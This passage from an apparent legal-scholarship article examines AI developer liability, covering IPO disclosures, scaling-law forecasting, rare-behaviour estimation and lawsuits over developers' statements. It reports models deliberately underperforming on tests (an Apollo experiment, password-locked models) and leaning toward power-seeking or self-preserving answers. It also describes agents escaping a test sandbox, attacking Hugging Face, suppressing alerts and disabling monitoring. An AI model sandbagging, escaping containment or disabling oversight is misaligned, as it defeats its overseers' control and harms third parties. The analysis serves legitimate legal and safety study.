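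The wording for 2 November comes partly from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the comparison of the three versions comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The admission about past failures replaced a hypothetical risk with an actual one, the kind of change the Facebook ruling encourages.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the system card is an assessment of one model, while the filing is a forecast of where the company's research is heading.

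The statutory safe harbour does not cover the forecast because it appeared in a registration statement for an initial public offering (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion later in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may be able to claim the safe harbour if it repeats the forecast in a later annual report.

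If the acceleration never came and the shares fell, buyers could not win under Section 11 just by showing that Anthropic was wrong, because *Omnicare* treats an expectation as an opinion. They would have to show that the company did not hold that expectation or had left out something important about its basis. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence that the outside evaluator found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but investors still have little to judge the forecast by.

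The forecast was also unusual for an IPO. The silence Rose describes mainly affects good news, since shareholders rarely sue a company for doing better than it warned. Anthropic presented the acceleration as a risk, but an investor could equally read it as a sign that the company was pulling ahead of its rivals.

Other companies' filings offer less to compare. Microsoft's annual reports have warned that AI algorithms may be flawed and that AI systems may produce harmful content. Those warnings apply to every AI company and contain no predictions about a particular model. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), so outsiders cannot read it.

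### Investors and strangers

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that securities disclosure rules are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. A patient injured by an AI agent may never have heard of the developer, let alone read its prospectus.

The difference in reliance is smaller than it looks. Section 11 mostly doesn't require reliance, and *Basic* lets investors sue over statements they never saw, because the statements affected the price they paid. The patient in the clinic example could try a similar argument, that the developer's accuracy claim reached the patient by persuading the clinic to buy the agent. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, however, Judge Bloom refused to let the crash victims base a misrepresentation claim on the driver's reliance. The reasoning in *Basic* also works because the inflated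 price is itself the investor's loss. The patient was injured by a wrong dose, and the developer's claim was at most one of the reasons the clinic was using the agent that gave it.

Securities law also limits who can sue. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court confined private fraud suits under Rule 10b-5 to people who had bought or sold shares. The plaintiff, which said an overly gloomy prospectus had put it off buying, therefore lost. If the developer of the clinic's agent were a listed company, and its false claim about error rates had added $5 to its share price, an investor who bought 100 shares might recover $500. The patient, with a $40,000 injury caused by the same errors, would have no claim under securities law.

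A true warning can also protect a developer in a securities suit but hurt it in a negligence suit. When Anthropic tells investors that criminals could use its models to attack infrastructure, those investors will find it harder to claim later that the company hid the risk. A hospital shut down by such an attack could cite the same warning in a negligence suit to show that Anthropic had foreseen this kind of harm, though a warning written for investors might be too general to help prove carelessness.

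The argument for letting cautions protect a company doesn't apply to injured strangers either. An investor who reads a warning can pay less for the shares, buy fewer of them or stay away. The patient had no such choice, and a caution in the developer's prospectus would not have prevented the wrong dose. Some legislators would nevertheless give AI developers immunity if they publish reports, an arrangement similar to the safe harbour.

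The *Omnicare* inquiry into the basis for an opinion is more useful in a negligence case, where the plaintiff does not have to prove reliance. If a developer wrote that it did not expect its model to help with cyberattacks, a court could ask the same questions about how it had tested the model. Thin testing would be evidence of carelessness, even if every executive sincerely believed the statement. A developer that had tested thoroughly could use that as evidence of reasonable care, even though its forecast turned out to be wrong.

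## How accurately developers can predict what a model will do

A court can fairly blame a developer for failing to foresee a harm only if reasonable testing could have revealed it. How much testing reveals depends on what the developer is trying to predict. Before training a large model, researchers can forecast its average error on ordinary text quite precisely. Forecasts of its scores on particular tasks are less reliable, though they improved in 2026. Behaviour in use, which lawsuits are nearly always about, is the hardest to predict because customers send a model far more requests than any tester can, and different ones.

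### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts on average, so lower is better. A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to estimate the loss of a larger one. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models for a 2022 study:

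L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

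L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.53. If the developer then wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,900 times as much computing power, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97. A loss of 2.53 is roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 1.97 to that of choosing among seven.

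The constants that Hoffmann's team originally estimated give the same 2.53 for the small model but 1.92 for the large one. The gap is small, but the curve is nearly flat by then, so getting from 1.97 down to 1.92 would take about ten times more computing power by the refitted formula. The original team also reported confidence intervals so narrow that, as Besiroglu and colleagues calculate, they would have needed some 600,000 training runs. The cause was that the fitting software had stopped too early.

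Better software only partly solves the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier research and looked for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the one produced by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the set, reaching a given loss took 14 to 146 times as much computing power under the most pessimistic curve as under the most optimistic. A developer that publishes only one of these curves hides how much its prediction depends on which curve it chose.

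Forecasts of the loss can still be very accurate. The Marin Community, which trains models in the open, registered a prediction for the largest model in its Delphi series before the run finished. The prediction came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and used 300 times less computing power than the run, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for one of the smaller models. The two findings are compatible because on a flat curve a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computing power.

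Accuracy also depends on how carefully the developer runs its small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. They found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They warn, however, that extrapolating a long way compounds small errors. A court could therefore assess the quality of a forecast as it would any other precaution.

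A model's loss does not measure what the model can do. For example, nobody can tell from a loss of 1.97 whether a model will write working malware or misread a prescription.

### Scores on particular tasks

Lower loss usually goes with better performance, but the relationship varies by task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

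How researchers set up a test also affected the trend. On one set of common-sense questions, scores followed a smooth curve in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's. The second team had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. The 39 per cent figure covers one collection of tasks and one simple kind of formula, so it doesn't measure how often a leading developer's own forecasts fail, but it does show that developers cannot assume a trend exists without checking.

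Sudden improvements are the most worrying for safety, and some have a simple explanation. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Someone who records only completed tasks will see almost no successes for a long time and then a leap, although the model's skill at each step improved steadily. Similarly, Delphi's smaller models score near chance while the probability they give to correct answers rises smoothly.

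In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful information from models that score almost zero. They give a small model part of a worked solution, such as the first tenth, then the first fifth, and so on. (They also tried hiding random words of the solution, and blending in the predictions of a stronger model.) With enough help even a weak model gets some answers right, and its score rises smoothly as the help increases. In its simplest form, their formula is

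accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the size of the model or its training run on a logarithmic scale, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate the three β values from small models at every level of help. They then put in the size of the large model and set H to zero, which gives a forecast of its score without hints.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9 per cent on a test of school mathematics. This method predicted that score to within 3 percentage points from models that had each used at most a thousandth of the computing power. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

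*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional formula.

These are large improvements, but an error of four percentage points can still matter. If a developer expects a model to succeed at 2 per cent of hacking exercises and it succeeds at 6, attackers succeed three times as often as forecast. Giving hints also requires a worked solution or a stronger model to supply them. A developer will often have solutions for a standard set of exercises, but it can't write them for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

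### Rare behaviour in use

A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of missing a dangerous answer that appears once in 100,000, yet that answer will appear about ten times in a million conversations. Even if a developer finds no errors in 1,000 representative questions, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For the clinic in the earlier example, which sends its agent 5,000 questions a year, that would still allow up to 15 wrong answers a year.

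Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate such risks without running millions of tests. A model's answers vary, so a question that it refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer occasionally. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used this in four steps:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, by asking many times or by reading the probability from the model's own calculations.
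2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such questions are.
4. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst question would be among 10,000 or 90,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with what happened in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this kind of forecast, 72 per cent of estimates were that close. Estimates that were too low, the worse error for safety, occurred 34 per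 cent of the time with this method and 72 per cent of the time with a simpler statistical method.

A second experiment covered ordinary business use. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that a deployer might write, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked whether any would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points for questions where no instructions in the small sample had led the model to choose such an answer, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

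A tenfold error in the estimated probability of harm can change the outcome of a negligence case. In the clinic example, an expected loss of $80,000 made a $10,000 safeguard look required. If the true probability were a tenth of the estimate, the expected loss would be $8,000, and omitting the safeguard would look reasonable. Even so, a rough estimate is far better than none.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that real requests resemble the test requests. Criminals change their approach when it fails, and deployers find new uses. Jones and colleagues did not study either problem. They also checked forecasts only up to 500,000 requests, while popular models handle billions.

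A forecast of how often a behaviour will occur also doesn't show what it will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that developers could use before release to find realistic examples of a rare behaviour, such as a model suddenly swearing or switching languages. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which collects real examples by running the model many times and then trains a copy to produce more. The baseline needs some starting examples, and finding them takes a great many runs when the behaviour is very rare.

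### Why tests can understate what a model can do

A developer can also test a finished model thoroughly and still underestimate what it will do, often because of weak elicitation. A tester who asks each question once, in plain words and without tools, may get much less out of the model than a customer with a better prompt, a web browser and a hundred attempts. Jones and colleagues saw this on a small scale when questions that were usually refused yielded useful instructions after enough repetition.

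*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra computing power in training would have improved a model as much as techniques such as better prompting or access to tools. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The estimates predate today's agents, so they are only a guide to scale, but they suggest that a customer can cheaply raise a model's capabilities well beyond what its developer measured.

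Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that ordinary tests miss. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability in full, without the password. Developers can use the same technique in their own tests, and so can anyone who downloads a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run and modify it.

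Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then changes its behaviour, which sometimes happens. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documents implying that the company would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored highly. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The researchers created that conflict on purpose, and arithmetic is easy to check, so little can be inferred about how often this happens in real testing. But the experiment does show that a low score can far understate a model's ability even when nobody at the company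 intended to mislead.

All three problems mostly cause tests to understate a model's ability. A model that completes a task can do it, at least under those conditions, but a failure shows only that one attempt with one set of tools did not work. A developer can therefore support the statement "it solved three of our 40 hacking exercises" with a test log, but would need much more evidence to support "it cannot help with hacking". Safety scores can be too high, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

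### Which way forecasters have erred

Predictions about AI progress in general have also tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who had assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

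| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
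| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but had not expected a score of 97 per cent until 2030. One mistake Todd admits to is counting progress in percentage points when it is steady on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, but forecasters who treat it as a gain of two points will expect the next step to be small as well.

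Not every forecast was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters therefore mostly underestimated what models can do, more than what happens when people use them. This distinction complicates liability because injuries depend on both.

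This is one writer's assessment of a fairly small number of questions over a period when progress sped up. Several of the outcomes are also related, so the mistakes are not independent. The forecasters also weren't trying to predict what one company's next model would do, with access to that company's data. Todd's record of company leaders' predictions is still relevant to foreseeability. If the heads of AI companies were nearly right about the pace of progress when most outsiders were wrong, a developer can't easily defend itself by saying that superforecasters were surprised too. But executives also have products to sell and shares to promote, and they may have been right partly by luck. Their optimism doesn't prove that they knew which abilities were coming.

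### What a developer can fairly be asked to state

Todd's ranges did better than single figures, but only three of five outcomes fell inside them, and the other two were much higher. A developer has better data about its own model and can at least report how uncertain its measurements are. Researchers already do this for scaling laws. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, gives statistical intervals for its forecasts of seven large training runs that it left out of the fit.

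The developer of the clinic's agent said that it got 2 per cent of test questions wrong. If the test had 500 questions, that is ten mistakes, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1 to 3.6 per cent. Over 5,000 similar questions a year, the clinic should then expect between 50 and 180 wrong answers. A more useful statement would read something like this:

> In March 2026 we gave the agent access to the order database and asked it 500 customer questions about orders, bills and deliveries, each once. We estimate an error rate of 1 to 3.6 per cent on questions of this kind, with 95 per cent confidence. We tested no medical questions. This estimate expires after six months, or earlier if we change the model or the customer connects new tools.

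The clinic can use the range to decide how many mistakes to plan for. The test conditions would let someone compare the published rate with records from later use. The expiry date is needed because better prompts, new tools and fine-tuning can quickly make a measurement out of date. After that date, the developer should have to test again, and it should remain responsible for a model it continues to sell. A company that releases a model's weights cannot recall every copy, so it has more reason to test, before release, what cheap fine-tuning can do.

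A developer that forecasts a dangerous ability should also say how hard it tried to bring the ability out, and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A figure below 5 per cent after a week of expert prompting and fine-tuning is much better evidence than the same figure after one afternoon with a basic prompt, though neither justifies saying that the model "cannot" do something.

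No developer could meet a duty to predict specific events, such as which patient will get a wrong dose and when. But the evidence on rare behaviour suggests that developers can often estimate, at least roughly, how frequently a class of harm will occur. They can test in advance for classes such as wrong medical advice, help with a cyberattack and an agent exceeding its instructions. Negligence law requires foresight at about this level of detail, and Abungu's fixed categories of harm would require even less. A developer that tested for a class of harm and found a rate of 1 in 10,000 has foreseen the next case, even if it could not have predicted the exact conversation.

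The evidence gives developers more protection when an entirely new ability appears. Developers can't use hints to forecast a score on a test that doesn't exist, and the method of Jones and colleagues can only count a behaviour that has been defined. A court should then look at how the developer searched for new abilities. Rane suggests asking whether it used state-of-the-art evaluations or was wilfully blind. A company that tested widely, tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities and published its ranges could fairly say that a reasonable developer would also have missed the new one. A company that had run only the same 500 questions about parcels would have a much weaker defence.

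## How developers' own statements are being used in court

Lawyers on both sides of AI cases already quote developers' statements. The closest current test of claim-based liability is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It concerns a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

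California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the company's warnings about AI as evidence that the company could foresee the attack. It also alleges that the company's assurances about safe testing misled the public.

### Warnings as evidence of foresight

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Both descriptions could be right, because a company can foresee something that has never happened before.

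How much the warnings prove depends on how a court describes the harm. A decade of warnings plainly covers a cyberattack carried out by an AI system, but a general warning proves much less if the harm is described as a developer's own agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company. For example, OpenAI researchers helped write a well-known 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, but it was about people misusing the technology.

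Bonta's case for foreseeability rests on more than the warnings. He alleges that OpenAI knew these models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish a task, and that during experiments it deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its released models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already got out. If he can prove these allegations, they will show foresight far better than any public warning. But the last one shows that OpenAI knew about the danger only if it ignored the signs. If it missed them, it can be blamed only for not looking.

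The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". These quotes are weaker evidence of what the company thought, because under California's rules of evidence an employee's statement counts as the employer's only if the employee had authority to speak for it.

### Assurances as misleading statements

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to stop a model from causing damage outside them. Bonta says this was misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Because the alleged wrong is the statement itself, he does not need to prove that anyone could have foreseen the attack.

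He relies on two areas of California law. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and treats a statement as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to show that any particular person relied on the statement, whereas the victims in *Benavides v. Tesla* lost their misrepresentation claim for lack of reliance.

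The other basis is *public nuisance*, an interference with rights shared by a whole community. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home use. The state had to show that they knew of the danger when they promoted it, and the evidence included an early twentieth-century Sherwin-Williams company magazine that described white lead as a poison. The companies later settled for $305 million. The case is useful to Bonta, but lead paint was already in people's houses, while most of the harm he wants to prevent would come from future attacks. He will have to persuade a judge that exposing the public to that risk is a nuisance.

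Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees.

The size of the penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In a California case over pelvic mesh implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million because the courts charged $1,250 for each misleading communication to doctors and patients.

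The figure of 80 also supports the deception claim, since OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The comparison is fair only if both figures count the same kind of event. A "loss of control" could be anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to one breaking into a government database. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give him the details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him on what OpenAI did provide, which included "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

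Smalley also reports OpenAI's public response that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found. The company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If other companies have found the same problem, that might help OpenAI against a charge of carelessness, although following industry custom is not a complete defence. It wouldn't help much against a charge of deception, because it wouldn't show that OpenAI described its own testing truthfully.

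OpenAI's own warnings might give it a better defence. It could argue that anyone who had heard ten years of them would not have taken its assurances as a promise that nothing could escape. This would put Bonta's two arguments in some tension, because the more clearly OpenAI warned of the danger, the harder it is to argue that the company hid it. But a general warning about cyberattacks does not contradict a specific claim of constant oversight. If nobody was watching the agents, that claim was misleading, however often OpenAI had said that AI was dangerous.

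Some of Bonta's evidence dates from after the attack. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI's research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These reports support his request for a court order because they suggest that the danger continues, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI foresaw in July.

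### How far the case can serve as a precedent

As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on any part of the case. Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", meaning he has grounds for them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI may settle, and a trial judge's ruling against it would not bind other courts.

The facts also differ from those of an ordinary injury claim. The models were in internal testing, so no customer had bought them and OpenAI had declared no intended use. The disputed statements describe how the company runs its tests, so a ruling on them would give little guidance on how courts should treat an error rate in a system card or the words "not for medical advice".

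The plaintiff is a state, which can ask for a court order without proving that a particular person was injured or that OpenAI owed that person a duty. Foreseeability is not a formal element of the unfair competition claim, so a judge could agree that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" without deciding whether a hospital hit by a similar attack could sue for negligence.

Eight other states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate consumer protection suits against OpenAI on 14 October, using the same lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, opens with the words "Not so." and a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

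### A published scorecard as a defence

Developers also cite their own statements to show that they were careful. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and for violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

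In its formal answer, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o before release. It said this included state-of-the-art testing on users' mental health, and that the model passed, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". OpenAI has also said that the family's original complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats.

The family also relies on OpenAI's documents. According to TIME, the company's 2022 behaviour guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI changed them to say that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The family's lawyer calls these rules contradictory. OpenAI could reply that cutting off someone in distress may also do harm. Even so, the change shows that people at the company had considered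 this exact situation, so it is much better evidence of foresight than a general statement that chatbots can be harmful. The family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google.

The scorecard's value as a defence depends on whether the test resembled the way people used the model. A model can respond well to a single alarming message and badly after weeks of conversation with the same person. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A jury would want to know whether the company had tested long conversations before release and, if not, whether a reasonable developer would have.

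The rules of evidence also favour the plaintiff. A plaintiff can generally quote a company's statements against it, but a company that offers its own published statement to prove that the statement is true faces a hearsay objection. To prove the results in its scorecard, OpenAI would probably need to produce the underlying test records or call the people who ran the tests, whom the family's lawyers could then question.

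### What developers plead

Many scholars expect foreseeability to be the main obstacle in AI cases. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), for example, argues that an AI system's autonomy "obscures the foreseeability and intent" on which the law depends. It gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material, and everyone involved can say they never asked for the copying.

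Ramakrishnan examined developers' responses to lawsuits over dangerously misaligned models and found that no developer had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

Developers have good reasons not to plead unpredictability. A developer that says it could not have controlled its model invites the question of why it released the model, and Ramakrishnan thinks such a defence could lead a jury to award punitive damages. Drug law has a parallel in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. The company cannot escape liability by showing that no warning would have made the drug safe, because it could have kept the drug off the market.

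The finding is based on a small group of early cases, many of them against one company, and written answers do not show what lawyers will argue at trial. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, which gives them another reason to avoid the subject.

Developers still dispute foreseeability when a *user* does something unexpected. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* lists "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes of Adam's death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman was planning. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could give advice on violence and weapons. Both could be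 true, since OpenAI could know that some users will ask for such advice without knowing that this one would act on it.

In practice, foreseeability may matter less than the scholarly debate suggests when a model misbehaves, and more when a person misuses it. When a model misbehaves, the argument moves to breach, where a developer's statements have a different use. The Raine family can ask whether OpenAI did the testing it said it did, and whether that testing was good enough. Neither question requires settling how predictable language models are. Limiting statements and usage policies matter more in misuse cases, because they show which kinds of misuse the developer had in mind.

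### Internal documents

A developer's public statements reveal only the part of its knowledge that it chose to publish. A plaintiff whose case survives early attempts to dismiss it can usually demand the rest through *discovery*, the stage when each side must give the other relevant documents and let its witnesses be questioned under oath. An AI company's documents could include unpublished test results, drafts of the system card, risk assessments and messages about whether to delay a launch. The company can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also withhold its lawyers' advice, but it usually cannot withhold a test result just because it sent a copy to a lawyer.

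The case of the chemical company DuPont shows how damaging such records can be. For decades DuPont used PFOA, a chemical for making Teflon, at a plant in West Virginia. In 1999 a local farmer whose cattle were dying sued, and his lawyer, Rob Bilott, eventually obtained more than 110,000 pages of company documents. They showed that in 1991 DuPont's scientists had set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for PFOA in drinking water, and that the company had found about three times that level in a local water supply. DuPont did not tell the people who drank the water. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims.

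DuPont's limit resembles the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks. The company rather than a regulator had set the limit, and having put it in writing, DuPont could not easily argue that a reading three times higher was no cause for concern. An AI developer that sets a limit for dangerous behaviour, measures a higher rate and releases the model anyway would leave a similar record.

Internal documents can prove what a company knew without proving that its product hurt the plaintiff. In 2000 the head of research at Merck wrote in an email that the heart problems in a trial of its painkiller Vioxx were "clearly there". Merck kept selling the drug until 2004. A Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken it, but in 2008 an appeals court threw out the award because she had not shown that a blood clot caused his death. Plaintiffs suing AI developers will face the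 same difficulty whenever a model's answer was only one influence on what somebody did.

In the clinic example, the developer published an error rate of 2 per cent on questions about orders, bills and deliveries. Suppose it had also privately tested the agent on 200 questions about medication and found 24 wrong answers. The published figure would still be true, and the patient might never learn of the medication result without a lawsuit. Discovery would show that the developer knew of a 12 per cent error rate on the kind of question that injured the patient. With only the system card, the patient's lawyer would have to argue about medication errors using a figure for orders, bills and deliveries.

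Ramakrishnan points out that safety records can demonstrate a company's diligence, but can also help to prove causation and show that the company knew of a risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. An attorney general can ask for such records before suing, as Bonta did with a subpoena on 30 September, while private plaintiffs normally have to sue first. Bonta complained about how little he received, which suggests that this power is less useful in practice than it sounds.

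### Does free speech limit the use of statements?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution probably wouldn't stop a plaintiff from using OpenAI's statements about risk if they served only as evidence. OpenAI might object that the court would be punishing it for talking about risk, since the amendment protects companies' speech as well as people's. But in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment "does not prohibit the evidentiary use of speech" to prove a person's motive or intent. By the same reasoning, a warning about cyberattacks can help show what its author knew.

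Courts are more careful when the speech is itself the offence. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for uses the FDA had not approved. The majority concluded that the government had prosecuted him for his words, which it could not do if they were truthful and the use was lawful. The ruling did not forbid prosecutors from using a seller's words as evidence of a drug's intended use.

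Bonta's deception claim directly challenges OpenAI's statements, so its success may depend on whether they were *commercial speech*. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is false or misleading. The leading California case, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), arose under the same unfair competition law. Nike had defended its factories' working conditions in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these could be commercial speech, because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without deciding it.

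Under *Kasky*, a page for customers that describes how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably count as commercial speech. An executive's testimony to Congress about the dangers of AI would not, and blog posts about safety might or might not. The court in *Garcia* left open the separate question of whether a chatbot's own answers are protected speech. California has a procedure for quickly dismissing lawsuits that target speech on public issues. It exempts enforcement actions by the attorney general, but a private plaintiff who sued over the same statements might have to overcome it.

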